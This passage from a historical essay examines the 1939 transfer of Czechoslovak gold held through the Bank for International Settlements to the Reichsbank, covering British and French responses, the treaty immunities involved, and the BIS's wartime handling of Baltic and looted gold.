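Waiting for the board might still have mattered, because it would have given governments and courts ten more days and made seventeen people answerable for the decision.

### What could the BIS know on 20 March?

In its history of the period, the BIS now writes that Prague issued the order days after the German occupation, "as it later transpired, under duress". The wording implies that the bank learned of the duress only afterwards. The BIS made its decision on or around Monday 20 March, the only full working day between Prague's order and its own. By then the following had happened:

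| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Slovakia declares independence |
| 15 March | German troops occupy Prague |
| 16 March | Simon tells the Commons that the government has asked the Bank of England to hold Czechoslovak assets |
| 17 March | The British Treasury extends the request to all financial institutions |
| 18 March | The National Bank orders its gold in London transferred to the Reichsbank |
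| 20 March | Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, declares that the changes Germany has made by force have no legal basis |

The BIS had access to all of this, since it had the order and the rest was public. Other governments had still not settled whether to recognize the annexation, and Britain had not done so even at the end of May. However, a British minister's opinion about legality did not bind the BIS, which was in Basel.

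The order itself was evidence of duress, because a central bank in an occupied city was handing its reserves to the occupier's central bank. The Financial News thought it obvious, without any special inquiry, that the National Bank would not have done this willingly. In normal times, a transfer of gold to the Reichsbank might have had an innocent reason, such as a payment that had fallen due, but nobody at the BIS is on record as having offered one.

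The bank lacked testimony on 20 March, but received it in October in Malík's letter from Paris. As Michálek describes it, the president's reply of 29 October confirmed that the letter had arrived, which does not mean he agreed with it. The president was still Beyen, who had acted on Malík's signature in March. His successor took office on 1 January 1940, according to the BIS (1940).

The letter became important after the war. By 1948 Malík and Veněk, who had negotiated in Berlin over the Sudeten gold, were both dead. According to Michálek, the Czechoslovak government therefore asked the Tripartite Commission to accept the exchange of letters as evidence for both the Sudeten gold and the London gold.

 

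The phrase "later transpired" is therefore accurate about Malík's statement but misleading about the suspicion, which had already divided the BIS's managers in March. It also fits poorly with Beyen's own defence. He said that pressure on the National Bank was not the BIS's concern, so in his view it made no difference when the BIS found out. He did not claim to have been unaware of any pressure.

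### Conflicts of interest

Some contemporaries thought that the appeal to banking principle hid other motives. Strabolgi made the harshest accusations in the Hansard debate. He said, without offering evidence, that Beyen had "well-known Nazi sympathies". He also said that Norman and Sir Otto Niemeyer, the other British director, had insisted in 1937 on making Paul Hechler, a German, general manager against French opposition. If they did, they failed, because Auboin got the post and Hechler was his assistant. Hechler was probably the "German manager" who sided with Beyen in Butterworth's account. It is unsurprising that he favoured a transfer to his own country's central bank, but Beyen made the decision.

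Beyen's next job is a more substantial reason to question his motives. Butterworth wrote in June that Beyen had already accepted an important position with Lever Brothers and Unilever in London, starting at the end of the year, and that the company had large German interests. Strabolgi said the company also had Reichsmark credits frozen in Germany. Anyone about to join such a company had a reason not to offend Berlin. But Butterworth did not say whether Beyen had accepted the job before 20 March, and he warned that it was "usually unfair" to attribute motives on insufficient facts. There is no evidence that Unilever asked for anything or that Beyen had the job in mind.

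The board did not make the decision, so Walther Funk's seat on it cannot directly explain the transfer. His presence does weaken the claim that this was a routine matter between central banks, since sending gold to the Reichsbank meant sending it to the German government. *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp* (Roufos, 2024) quotes a telegram of 14 March 1939, the day before the occupation, reporting Funk's view that the Reichsbank might become "more definitely a constituent part of the totalitarian state".

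The BIS also had more than half of its own assets invested in Germany, which was still paying interest on them. Refusing the order might have put those payments at risk. Germany had kept paying after the BIS protested to it over the Austrian loan in 1938, but it might have reacted more strongly to losing 23 tonnes of gold than to a letter of protest. The earlier case shows only that the BIS could oppose Germany to some extent without losing the interest.

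A banker with no ties to Germany could have made the same decision as Beyen from habit, as Wardington's speech demonstrates, so none of these interests is needed to explain it. They matter because they gave outsiders grounds to doubt a decision that Beyen had taken quickly and without the board.

### Would a trustee have acted differently?

The BIS acted as a banker for the Czechoslovak gold, but it had different roles for two German loans. Its *Fifth Annual Report* (1935) lists it as trustee for the bondholders of the Young Loan, which Germany had raised abroad in 1930, and as agent of the trustees for the 1924 Dawes Loan. Its conduct in those roles gives some idea of what it did when it owed a duty to someone other than the party giving instructions.

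In May 1933 Germany announced that it would pay the interest on the Young Loan in paper dollars instead of gold. Paper dollars had lost value since the United States left the gold standard. The BIS replied that it could not recognise the change because it was contrary to Germany's obligation, according to the United Press Association's *Young Plan Loan*. The bank checked a government's formal notice against what the loan agreement promised the bondholders, instead of simply accepting it.

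The trustee could object but could not make Germany pay. Accominotti, Albers and colleagues (2024) describe how Germany's payment difficulties ended in a complete moratorium on its foreign debts in June 1934, after which the creditor countries competed for the little foreign currency it had. Britain secured good terms in an agreement of 1 November 1934, in which Germany promised full interest on bonds that were British-owned on 15 June (Hansard 1937). Neville Chamberlain, then Chancellor, had told the Commons in July that Germany refused the same treatment to foreigners living abroad who owned bonds from the same London issue (Hansard 1934). A trustee owes the same duty to every holder of a bond, but what a holder received depended on which government had bargained for him.

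Trustees did not always act together, either. In June 1938 the trustees of two other Austrian loans protested to Germany in the strongest terms about missed payments. The Bay of Plenty Times' *Loan Interest* (1938) reported that the Italian trustee regretted he could not join them. He presumably had the same legal duty as his colleagues, but Italy was Germany's ally.

The BIS was in a far stronger position with the gold than any of these trustees. The bars were in London in its own name, so it could protect them by doing nothing and did not have to extract money from Germany. If the BIS had owed a trustee's duty, Beyen would have had to decide whether the transfer was good for the beneficiary rather than whether the signatures were valid, and it is hard to see how he could have approved it. He could also have asked a court for guidance without seeming to take sides. Swiss courts had already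 ruled on the BIS's functions as trustee of the Young Loan, according to the entry for a file from 1936 and 1937 in the archive inventory *International Debts*.

Much would have depended on how the agreement named the beneficiary. If it had named only the National Bank and let the bank's directors decide what was good for it, whoever controlled the directors would have controlled the gold, as in 1939. To prevent this, the agreement would have had to separate the people who benefited from the people who signed the orders, for instance by suspending all orders while a foreign army occupied Prague.

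A trustee that went to court in March 1939 might eventually have lost, but keeping the case going until September would have been enough to stop the transfer. Britain went to war that month and told the Bank of England to stop carrying out BIS orders that might benefit the enemy.

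## Why did Britain and France not stop the transfer?

The National Bank of Czechoslovakia held 55 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England, roughly half in its own name and the rest through the BIS. On 18 March 1939 it tried to move gold from both holdings, but Britain stopped only one of the transfers.

| | Held in the National Bank's name | Held through the BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in March 1939 | about 27 tonnes | about 28 tonnes |
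| The Bank of England's customer | National Bank of Czechoslovakia | BIS |
| Treaty immunity | none | Hague agreements (1930) and Brussels Protocol (1936) |
| Result of the order of 18 March | blocked | 23 tonnes went to the Reichsbank |

The 27 tonnes is what remains after subtracting the BIS holding from the total. At £7.42 an ounce it was worth roughly £6.4 million.

### A request that covered both holdings

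The British block began on 16 March, when the government asked the Bank of England to consult it before making exceptional transfers. Simon announced the request in reply to George Strauss, a Labour MP who wanted to keep Prague's gold from the German authorities. Hansard (1939) records that the request covered "Czecho-Slovak gold or balances". Parliament then gave the block legal force with the Czecho-Slovakia (Restrictions on Banking Accounts, etc.) Act. According to *Diary, Book 199*, both houses had passed it by 27 March. Czech refugees could still withdraw money, and some payments could go out under contracts made before the occupation.

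The Act cannot explain why the two holdings were treated differently, because it was not yet law on 21 March, when the Bank of England carried out the BIS's order. The only obstacle to moving either holding that day was the government's request, whose wording covered both. The Bank of England was fairly sure that the BIS's No. 2 account was Czechoslovak, yet it moved £5.6 million of gold out of it and, according to Simon, did not tell the government. The Bank could argue that its customer was the BIS and that it therefore did not regard the gold as Czechoslovak, but this was a very narrow reading of a request made five days earlier in reply to a question about keeping gold from Germany.

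The Bank seems to have doubted whether it could lawfully block even the first holding. Harry White of the US Treasury wrote in a memorandum of 27 June, in *Diary, Book 199*, that Lord Halifax had discussed this with an American official on 17 March. Citing Simon, Halifax reportedly said that the Bank believed it could not refuse drafts on gold held for Czechoslovakia. The story had passed through several people before White recorded it. If it is right, the Bank took a legal risk over Prague's own account because the government had asked it to.

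### What the treaties protected

Simon attributed the different treatment to the BIS's immunity. In the Commons debate of 26 May, which the *Diary* reproduces, he said that the governments behind the BIS had promised it "complete immunity from all forms of restriction and interference". The promise, made at The Hague in 1930 and again in the Brussels Protocol of 1936, covered both the BIS's own property and whatever it held for others. The Bank of England counted seventeen governments as parties to the original agreement, including those of Britain and France.

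The immunity therefore depended on whose name was on the account. Parliament could block gold that Prague deposited directly with the Bank of England, but blocking the same gold deposited through the BIS would have broken a treaty. Simon said this was one reason the government had left BIS gold out of the Act.

The rules were also hard to change. When Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, proposed a conference of the signatories, Simon replied that he did not expect them to agree unanimously. Hansard (1939) also reports his advice that the immunities could end only "by common agreement between all the Governments" concerned. Germany was one of those governments, so it could veto any reform meant to prevent another such transfer.

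### Whose claims did the block protect?

Butterworth thought the block had more to do with debts than with punishing Germany, which the public took to be its purpose. He explained in *Diary, Book 199* that the British government had ordered guns, gun steel and armour plate from Czech munitions firms and had paid a third of the price on signing the contracts. British banks and bondholders also had claims.

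Butterworth put the blocked assets at about £16 million, of which the Treasury regarded £14.25 million as firm. This included bank balances and securities as well as the gold. On 5 June Captain Harry Crookshank, a Treasury minister, gave MPs an estimate of £14 million to £15 million and listed the claims received so far:

| British claim on the blocked assets | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repayment of the Treasury's advance to Czechoslovakia | £6.0 million |
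| Unspent part of a British gift, to go to a refugee fund | £3.5 million |
| Bank balances and similar claims | about £3.5 million |
| Bonds, at face value | about £2.5 million |
| Total | about £15.5 million |

These claims alone matched or exceeded the assets, and they did not include British stakes in Czech industry and property, which Crookshank said he could not easily put a figure on.

The first two items came from £10 million that Britain had made available after Munich, of which Czechoslovakia had drawn only £3.25 million by mid-March. Britain could hardly claim back £9.5 million unless the blocked assets included the undrawn money, so it was presumably protecting a good deal of its own money.

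Simon was not sure that Britain could keep any surplus. He told MPs he found it hard to see on what principle the government could withhold it from, say, a private trader in Bohemia, even if it feared the Germans would take the money from him. Strauss wanted Britain to hold the surplus in trust for the Czechoslovak people, but the government had made no such promise. The block kept Prague's gold from Germany, but its purpose was to secure Britain's own claims, and a settlement with Berlin might have ended that protection.

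German officials arrived in London for talks on 18 May, and the Treasury told them that Britain would legislate to take over the Czechoslovak assets if negotiation failed. The talks soon broke off without a settlement. On 14 September, with Britain at war, the government postponed its scheme for paying the claims because of "existing pressure of work", as Hansard's *Czecho-Slovakia (Assets)* (1939) records. By then Germany had lost any chance of bargaining for the gold. Czechoslovakia's main postwar claims for looted gold do not include this gold.

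### Fournier telephones Norman

Fournier telephoned Norman on 22 March and proposed that they make the joint request to Beyen. He also suggested that both governors urge their finance ministries to protest together to Beyen. According to the Bank of England, Norman rejected both proposals. He thought it "wrong and dangerous" for a director to try to influence the president's decisions "for political reasons", particularly from a national standpoint.

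Norman made the serious argument that if British and French directors could press the president to hold back gold from Germany, German, Italian and Japanese directors could press him to hold back gold from another country. But Fournier wanted Beyen to wait for the board, not to decide in Czechoslovakia's favour, and a director could make that request about any disputed order.

The refusal mattered more than it seems because, although nearly all the gold was already in the Reichsbank's account, the swaps did not begin until the next day. To stop them, Beyen would have had to treat the gold as still in dispute and decline to arrange them. He might well have refused, since he thought the transfer proper, but a request from the governors of two founding central banks would have been hard to ignore. The Bank of England's history does not record Norman telling Fournier that the main transfer had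 taken place the day before.

Fournier informed his own government, which approached the British, though he could have written to Beyen himself. Butterworth judged that Fournier was unwilling to act alone, and the Financial News guessed that Paris did not want to disturb its relations with London. France had no power over gold bars in London, so without British help it could only protest in Basel or ask for a court ruling.

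### What the government knew on 24 March

Simon disclosed the dates gradually. On 26 May he said that a rumour had reached the Treasury towards the end of March, but that he could not say exactly when or from whom. On 20 June, according to Hansard, he dated the French request to 24 March but said the Treasury had already heard of the matter from "an indirect source". A week later he said that this information had also arrived on 24 March and concerned about £6 million (Hansard, 1939). On 29 June he said that the government had told the Bank of England about the French message and its own reply on 24 March (Hansard, 1939).

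If these dates are right, the government learned of the transfer, received the French request, answered it and informed the Bank on the same Friday. The Treasury may have known earlier. Butterworth thought that if Fournier had spoken to Norman, Norman would probably have told the Treasury. The Bank's history confirms that Fournier and Norman spoke, but does not mention Norman passing the news on. Simon denied that the Bank was his source.

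Stopping the transfer that Friday could perhaps still have saved the quarter of the bars that the Reichsbank did not swap, but stopping it on the 22nd could have saved far more.

The Act was not yet law either. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Liberal leader, later asked how Treasury officials could have known of the transfer and not told the Chancellor while Parliament was considering legislation against similar transfers. Simon replied that they had told him, but that the Protocol ruled out any action. He did not tell Parliament, which passed the Act without learning that £6 million had bypassed it.

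His government had another reason besides the treaty for holding back. According to a US embassy despatch of 1 June in the *Diary*, France wanted the BIS to obtain a decision from a Swiss court or the international court at The Hague before releasing the gold, but Britain declined to press for this because it had "no desire unnecessarily to irritate Germany". Asking for a ruling would not obviously have broken a promise of immunity from seizure, so Britain seems to have declined for reasons of policy more than of law.

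### The "mare's nest"

The story came out on 19 May, when the Financial News correctly reported that Germany had obtained about £6 million of Czech gold held in London in the BIS's name. The Daily Telegraph wrongly reported the same day that a German official named Wohlthat had been negotiating in London and that the Treasury had agreed to release £5 million to the BIS for the Reichsbank.

David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, read the Telegraph on his way to the Commons and raised its report in a debate on foreign affairs. No Treasury officials were there to advise the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain. Butterworth recounts that somebody telephoned a Treasury official named Waley, who had seen the Telegraph but not the Financial News, and that Waley denied the Telegraph's report. Chamberlain then told the House that the whole story was "a mare's nest". He was right that Wohlthat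 was not in London and that the Treasury had released nothing, but MPs could easily take him to mean that Germany had not received the gold.

The denial lasted only a few days. On 22 May, the Auckland Star reported, Crookshank acknowledged that the government had no power over gold held through the BIS, but said it would not release other Czech assets until somebody took on Czechoslovakia's obligations. The next day Strauss suggested that the BIS had held the gold in trust for the Czechoslovak people and that the government was conniving at a breach of that trust. Simon replied that Strauss had misunderstood and that the question was whether the Bank of England had to obey the BIS (Hansard, 1939).

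On 26 May the Commons debated the affair for several hours. Lloyd George compared Germany to a burglar who presents stolen bonds at a bank that knows about the burglary. Brendan Bracken, a Conservative, said that Norman and Sir Otto Niemeyer should have protested in Basel and, if they failed, resigned from the BIS board and withdrawn Britain's deposits. Sir John Wardlaw-Milne, also a Conservative, defended the Bank of England, saying that it had received the gold from the BIS and could not ask a depositor where the gold had come from.

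Simon admitted he did not know whether the gold was still in London, and doubted whether he was entitled to ask. William Wedgwood Benn, a Labour MP, suggested sending somebody from the House to find out. Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, said the transfer made it absurd to ask people to enlist and pay heavy taxes for rearmament. Simon promised to take legal advice.

### Did the Bank of England know whose gold it was?

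Simon did ask Norman, in a letter the same day. The Bank of England concedes in its history that Norman's answer of 30 May "did not answer the question". Norman wrote that the Bank held gold for the BIS from time to time but did not know whether the gold belonged to the BIS or its customers.

On 5 June Simon passed this on to the House, saying that MPs had been wrong to assume that the Bank knew of any Czechoslovak gold in a BIS account. He called the Bank's information "completely candid and honourable". According to the same history that summarises Norman's letter, the Bank had been fairly sure about the No. 2 account in March. Norman's answer left the Chancellor, and through him Parliament, with a false impression, even if a banker may distinguish between being fairly sure and knowing.

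Much of the case against the Bank depended on its knowing whose gold it was. Strauss said lawyers had told him that a bank may refuse to pay out money if it knows its customer holds the money in trust for somebody else and is giving it to a third party. On this view, if the Bank knew whose gold it was, it could have questioned the BIS's order without claiming any right to judge German policy.

The Financial News had predicted the change of defence on 31 May. It pointed out that the immunities bound governments, whereas the Bank of England was a private company and had signed no treaty. The paper wrote that international lawyers thought the Bank should have refused the BIS's order until a court had ruled on it. It expected the Bank to plead ignorance instead, but noted that this would be difficult because two of the Bank's directors sat on the BIS board.

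### The Law Officers' advice

Simon reported on 5 June that the Law Officers, the government's senior lawyers, had advised that the treaties prevented the government from taking any steps, "by way of legislation or otherwise", to stop the Bank from obeying the BIS (Hansard, 1939). The new Act did not cover such transfers, and if it had, the treaties would have obliged the Treasury to consent to them. The Law Officers also saw "no validity" in the suggestion that the Bank could have refused on its own initiative, and said that the Treasury had no way to get a court to decide the question.

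The advice about the government is persuasive, because a treaty promise not to interfere would mean little if a government could evade it by giving the Bank private instructions. But Simon gave no reasons for the advice about the Bank, which was the point in dispute. If the Bank had declined to act, the BIS or the Reichsbank would have had to sue, and a court would have heard the question even though the Treasury could not start a case itself. Butterworth wrote on 24 June that London had "by no means" accepted that court action was impossible.

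Some MPs worried more that a refusal would damage London as a financial centre. Sir Irving Albery argued that if Britain restricted the BIS's gold, depositors would stop trusting the Bank of England. Sir Herbert Williams asked whether a refusal would set off a panic withdrawal of foreign money. The danger was real, but Britain had already accepted some of it by blocking at least £14 million of other Czech assets.

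Other evidence suggests the Bank was less independent than Simon made out. An August article in The Spectator (1939) argued that the Bank had in practice become an arm of the Treasury since 1931. In February 1929 the Bank had raised interest rates without consulting the Chancellor, which the writer thought would have been inconceivable a few years later. Simon was also asking banks and investors to give up legal dealings in gold and foreign currency for national defence, yet he hesitated to ask Norman whether some gold was still in the vault. Butterworth thought the Treasury and the Bank worked very closely together and that both stressed the Bank's private status only when it suited them.

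### The order of 1 June

While the Law Officers were still considering the matter, the BIS sent the Bank of England another order, to sell £440,000 of gold from the BIS's No. 19 account and ship £420,000 more to New York. The gold had come to London from the Reichsbank. This time the Bank of England consulted Simon first, which it had not done in March, and he said he would like the Law Officers' opinion.

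The BIS then asked what was causing the delay and said that it would be inconvenienced because it had payments to make the next day. The Bank carried out the order on 1 June without waiting for the opinion. The Law Officers later agreed that the Bank had been right to do so.

This episode involved £860,000 of other gold, much less than the £5.6 million that Prague had lost. It still shows how the Bank weighed a short delay against a customer's convenience when it knew that the Chancellor wanted advice and that Parliament was watching. Before leaving for the BIS board meeting on 12 June, Norman wrote to Simon that MPs' questions had not changed his views and that he did not intend to change his conduct.

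### Was it appeasement?

Critics at the time called the affair financial appeasement, a theme echoed in the title of David Blaazer's 2005 article, *Finance and the End of Appeasement*. Brown and Simonnot (2020), who cite Blaazer's article in *How Gold Financed Nazi Germany*, call the episode "the Bank of England's delivery of Czech gold to Nazi Germany". That wording presents the Bank of England as the main actor and omits the BIS, which ordered the transfer.

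Appeasement explains the government's conduct better than it explains Norman's. The embassy despatch of 1 June describes a Cabinet in which appeasement "in one form or another" was still current, although the public and the government's own supporters in the Commons had hardened against Germany since Munich. This would explain why ministers did not seek a court ruling in March and why the anger in May surprised them. Norman, however, kept defending the BIS's immunities after war had begun, when this could no longer help keep the peace with Germany.

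### The treaties in wartime

On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war, Norman wrote to Sir Richard Hopkins at the Treasury. He had heard that the government no longer felt bound to respect the BIS's full immunities in wartime. In the letter, which the Bank of England quotes, he said he would accept the decision but called it "quite at variance" with the usual reading of the treaties and with what the Law Officers had said in June. He added that neutral countries would be surprised, and that German propaganda could say Britain ignored its international agreements whenever convenient.

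The Treasury did not answer these objections. It told the Bank to consult it before acting on any BIS order, and said it would approve an order only if satisfied that the order was unlikely to benefit the enemy. It held one pending order until the BIS explained who owned the assets. Neutral countries were to be assured that Britain would authorise orders shown to be on their behalf.

The Treasury had thus found that it could deal with the ignorance Norman pleaded in May simply by holding the order and asking the BIS. War changed the legal argument, and a government may reasonably claim powers in wartime that it lacks in peace. But Norman plainly thought the immunities still applied, and the government overrode them within days once it regarded Germany as an enemy.

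About five weeks into the war, France asked Britain to help stop the BIS from transferring more of Prague's gold to the Reichsbank. The gold, reportedly in Amsterdam and Bern, was presumably the 5.2 tonnes left over from the March order. Those 5.2 tonnes had gone from London to the two cities on 24 August. The Treasury could have stopped the transfer if the gold had stayed in London another two weeks.

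The Foreign Office was willing in principle to direct Norman and Niemeyer to protest and to ask the BIS president to refuse any transfer for the time being, provided that the French directors did the same. Yet in June Simon, the Chancellor, had told MPs that the British directors did not answer to the government. Norman decided that the question was one for the Chancellor and went to see him on 10 October. Halifax also attended the meeting, which was long and contentious, and that evening the Foreign Office sent its offer to Paris. Fournier had proposed much the same request to Norman on 22 March.

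## How did the BIS treat occupied countries' gold after 1939?

Some evidence suggests that the Reichsbank never got the 5.2 tonnes of Prague's gold that France tried to protect in October 1939. The BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997) lists everything that entered the Reichsbank's accounts with the BIS during the war, and nothing on the list came from Prague. Czechoslovakia also did not include the 5.2 tonnes in the losses it claimed after the war. These records do not prove that the BIS refused an order, because the National Bank may have spent the gold or sent it to Berlin by another route. But the BIS apparently did not make a second transfer like the one in March.

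### The neutrality declaration

The BIS board last met in June 1939. Once the war began, British, French and German directors could no longer meet, so the BIS suspended board meetings until the fighting ended. The directors approved the annual accounts and other necessary decisions by letter. The managers in Basel continued to run day-to-day business. They included Auboin and Hechler, who had been there in March 1939, and from January 1940 a new president, the American banker Thomas McKittrick.

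On 18 December 1939, after consulting the governors on the board, the BIS sent its members a declaration of how it would behave during the war. It promised to carry out only operations that were "above reproach both from the point of view of belligerents and neutrals". The BIS set itself three rules:

1. It would not carry out a financial operation for a belligerent's central bank on the market, or in the currency, of a country with which that belligerent was at war.
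2. It would not use its own assets on a belligerent's market to pay that country's enemy. Nor would it hold gold there in its own name for an enemy central bank.
3. Before every transaction it would satisfy itself that the first two rules did not apply, and would ask its correspondents for statements to that effect.

The second rule prohibited the kind of account in which the Reichsbank had held Prague's gold in London, but only between countries at war. Since Britain and Germany were at peace in March 1939, the first two rules would not have stopped the transfer. The third rule was a bigger change because the bank now promised to find out what an order was for, whereas Beyen had argued that it only needed to check whether the order was valid. However, the bank would look only for dealings between enemy countries. The rules did not mention stolen property or orders that an occupied central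 bank had signed under duress.

They also left the BIS free to deal with the Reichsbank in neutral countries. In October 1939 it had sold the Reichsbank two tonnes of gold in Bern, and that gold went to Berlin in November. In January 1940, weeks after the declaration, it sold another two tonnes, mostly in Stockholm. Over the whole war, it sold the Reichsbank about 5.5 tonnes.

Another transaction in October 1939 was more like the Prague affair. The BIS moved the Reichsbank's account for postal payments from London to Bern. The account held only about 60 kg of gold, but Britain and Germany were already at war. The BIS notes that the Bank of England would not have known whose gold it was.

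The declaration gave little guidance on what to do when a belligerent occupied a member's country, and the BIS's handling of dividends suggests it had no single policy. From the financial year 1940–41 it blocked the dividends of the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states. But from 1941 to 1944 it paid those of the Netherlands and of Bohemia and Moravia through the Reichsbank, which deducted the same sum from the interest it owed the BIS. Having a government in exile cannot explain the difference, because Norway and the Netherlands both had one in London.

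If the National Bank still owned all 4,000 Czechoslovak shares, its full dividend would have been:

4,000 shares × 37.5 Swiss gold francs = 150,000 Swiss gold francs a year

That is equivalent to about 44 kg of gold, which is little compared with 23 tonnes. But it meant that whatever the BIS owed Prague could reach it only through the Reichsbank.

### The gold of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

The Soviet Union occupied the three Baltic states in June 1940 and annexed them in August. Their central banks had used the BIS to move gold to safety, much as Prague had. Estonia shipped 1.6 tonnes to Stockholm before the war and another 1.1 tonnes to New York after it began. Latvia exchanged about 2.3 tonnes through the BIS, which at that time mostly supplied gold in New York for such swaps.

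According to the Bank of Lithuania, the occupation government asked foreign banks for Lithuania's gold after the annexation. Nearly all the countries concerned refused because they did not recognise the annexation. The problem was much the same as in March 1939.

The BIS did not hand the Baltic gold it held to the Soviet Union. Latvijas Banka's *Recovery of Latvia's Gold* (2017) reports that between November 1991 and May 1994 Latvia's central bank recovered 7.7 tonnes of gold from the BIS, the Bank of France, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. When Estonia's central bank became a BIS member again, Estonia regained its rights to the gold and other assets it had deposited there, according to the encyclopedia article *Eesti Pank*. The Estonian account was still open after the Soviet annexation, and on 18 November 1940 the BIS credited it with 6.5 grams of gold for a postal payment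 from Germany.

It is less clear how the BIS came to keep the gold. Neither Latvijas Banka nor the Bank of Lithuania mentions a specific order the BIS refused or legal advice it took. The BIS might have refused an order on its own initiative, or governments might have blocked the gold first. The BIS (1998) archive list includes a file on the Baltic gold deposits covering 1940 to 1967. The BIS also kept the Baltic banks' routine records, which it would normally have destroyed after ten years. Hechler's personal papers contain files on both the Baltic states and the "Czech gold affair", so a manager who had probably supported the March transfer also dealt with the later Baltic case.

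What is known of the circumstances suggests that keeping the Baltic gold was much easier than keeping Prague's would have been:

| | Prague, March 1939 | Baltic states, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the annexation | Governments had not settled their positions | The United States refused on 23 July; Britain never recognised it in law |
| British action | A request to the Bank of England, then an Act that left out BIS gold | A legal order covering all Baltic assets, including gold, in force by 13 August |
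| Occupier's seats on the BIS board | Three | None |
| Time to decide | About one working day | No known deadline; the board was not meeting |
| Legal advice | None reported before the transfer | Not established |
| Outcome | Gold transferred | Gold kept until the 1990s |

Recognition probably mattered most, because it gave the BIS a public reason to treat the new authorities' orders as invalid. Governments also acted earlier and more firmly. Hansard (1940) records that Britain's order covered Baltic gold, bank balances and securities by mid-August. The US government's *Tables and Charts* notes that Washington had frozen Norwegian and Danish assets in April, and eventually froze those of every European country except Britain. The BIS might therefore have been unable to release gold in London or New York even if it had wanted to, though it had more freedom over gold in Switzerland.

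The BIS also had less to lose by refusing the Soviet Union, whose central bank had no director in Basel and which was not among the BIS's important investment markets. The neutrality declaration does not explain the outcome, because its three rules concerned dealings between countries at war and the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Britain or Germany. It is hard to say whether the BIS had learned from the Czechoslovak transfer, because this occupier had no influence over it and the United States and Britain opposed handing over the gold.

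Britain's treatment of the Baltic states' gold shows that refusing to hand gold to an occupier does not guarantee that the owner keeps it. The Soviet authorities had seized British property in the Baltic states and refused to take over the states' foreign debts. Britain froze the gold in London to protect British interests, a minister said (Hansard (1990)). In 1967 it sold the gold, about 460,220 ounces or 14.3 tonnes (Hansard (1967)). The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the Commons that the proceeds had compensated British claimants under a 1968 agreement with Moscow (Hansard (1988)).

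Denza and Poulsen write that Britain developed "contested legal arguments on state recognition" to justify using the gold in this way. Britain never accepted the annexation in law, yet it used the annexed countries' reserves to settle claims arising from it. After the Baltic states regained their independence, Britain returned gold to them. It had sold the original deposits, so it must have supplied an equivalent amount.

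### Interest paid in gold

Germany kept paying interest on the BIS's Young Plan investments throughout the war. The Reichsbank paid in Swiss francs until March 1940, then made some payments in gold, and from January 1943 paid entirely in gold. To pay in gold, it sold the gold to the BIS and left the proceeds there as interest. The BIS puts the gold it received this way at 7.8 tonnes.

The Reichsbank also used its gold accounts at the BIS to pay 4.7 tonnes to the Yugoslav railways and 1.4 tonnes to other countries' postal services. In all, it delivered 13.5 tonnes of new gold to the BIS during the war.

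Allied investigators later found that 3,738 kg of this gold, or about 28%, was looted. The Germans had taken 2,094 kg from the Dutch central bank, 1,607 kg from the Belgian and 37 kg from the Italian. The Prussian Mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with pre-war dates.

According to the BIS's list of deliveries, bars that arrived between March and June 1943 were dated 1942, which showed that they had been cast during the war. From August 1943, nearly every delivery consisted of bars dated between 1934 and 1939. These bars weigh 3,770 kg in total, close to the weight of the looted gold, although the BIS does not say which bars were looted. A pre-war date would have suggested that Germany owned the gold before it invaded Belgium and the Netherlands.

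Under its neutrality rules, the BIS had to check whether a payment helped a belligerent operate on an enemy's market. Germany's interest payments in Switzerland did not, so the BIS could accept the gold without asking where it had come from. The BIS describes examining the bars' origin in detail after the war, but it describes no comparable check when they arrived.

McKittrick knew that the Reichsbank had looted gold. According to the US government report *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, he told an American official named Schmidt that the looted Belgian gold was still in the Reichsbank's vaults. He may have believed this, but believing it required trusting the Reichsbank to keep stolen gold apart from the gold it used to pay its debts.

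He also had public warnings. On 5 January 1943 the Allies declared transfers of property in occupied countries invalid even if they appeared legal, and in February 1944 they issued a separate declaration on gold. After the first declaration, the BIS accepted another 5.5 tonnes in Bern. In April 1945 the Reichsbank set aside 1.5 tonnes more for the BIS at Konstanz, just inside Germany, because the Swiss authorities refused to let the gold cross the border. Together these deliveries made up more than half of the new gold the BIS received from the Reichsbank.

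The BIS could argue that it was collecting a pre-war debt and that investigators traced less than a third of the gold to looting. It could have insisted on payment in Swiss francs, though the Reichsbank might then have had to sell gold to another buyer to get them. In a letter to Allied finance ministers on 2 May 1945, McKittrick maintained that the bank had complied with the Hague Convention of 1930. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, refused to reply.

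Wrenn (2022), in *The Bank for International Settlements*, is much harsher, arguing that the BIS "aided and abetted" the Nazi regime. He asks whether Germany could have occupied so many countries without help from the BIS and the Swiss National Bank. He also thinks Gianni Toniolo's history of the BIS is protective of the bank's reputation. The gold figures do not support so large a role for the BIS by itself. It received 1.6 tonnes of looted Belgian gold, while Michálek estimates that Germany stole 203 tonnes from Belgium. Still, the BIS failed to ask where its own gold came from, and its small share of the trade does not excuse that.

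### How the looted gold was returned

In June 1945 the US Treasury found evidence in Germany that the BIS had received remelted looted gold. The BIS opened its books to the Tripartite Commission, which compared them with captured records of the Reichsbank and the Prussian Mint. Investigators could trace the gold because the BIS had recorded where each bar went. It had already passed many of the bars on to the central banks of Romania, Yugoslavia, Bulgaria, Portugal and Switzerland.

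On 13 May 1948 the BIS agreed in Washington to return a rounded total of 3,740 kg of gold. On 24 June it delivered the gold to the common pool from which the commission compensated countries for looted gold. About 2,786 kg came from German bars that the BIS still held, and the other 954 kg came from its own gold at the Bank of England.

In exchange, Britain, France and the United States waived all claims against the BIS over looted gold that Germany had transferred to it. They did so on behalf of every government that had signed the Paris reparations agreement, including Czechoslovakia's. The waiver did not obviously cover Prague's 23 tonnes, because the BIS had transferred that gold to Germany. It may have covered the Sudeten gold that the BIS shipped to New York in March 1939, if the Reichsbank was the seller.

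The main evidence for these figures is the bank's own report. The accountants Coopers & Lybrand checked it against the BIS's records in 1997 and found no gold transactions with the Reichsbank missing from the report. They did not examine currency dealings or give an opinion on the background to the transactions.

### Why the BIS survived

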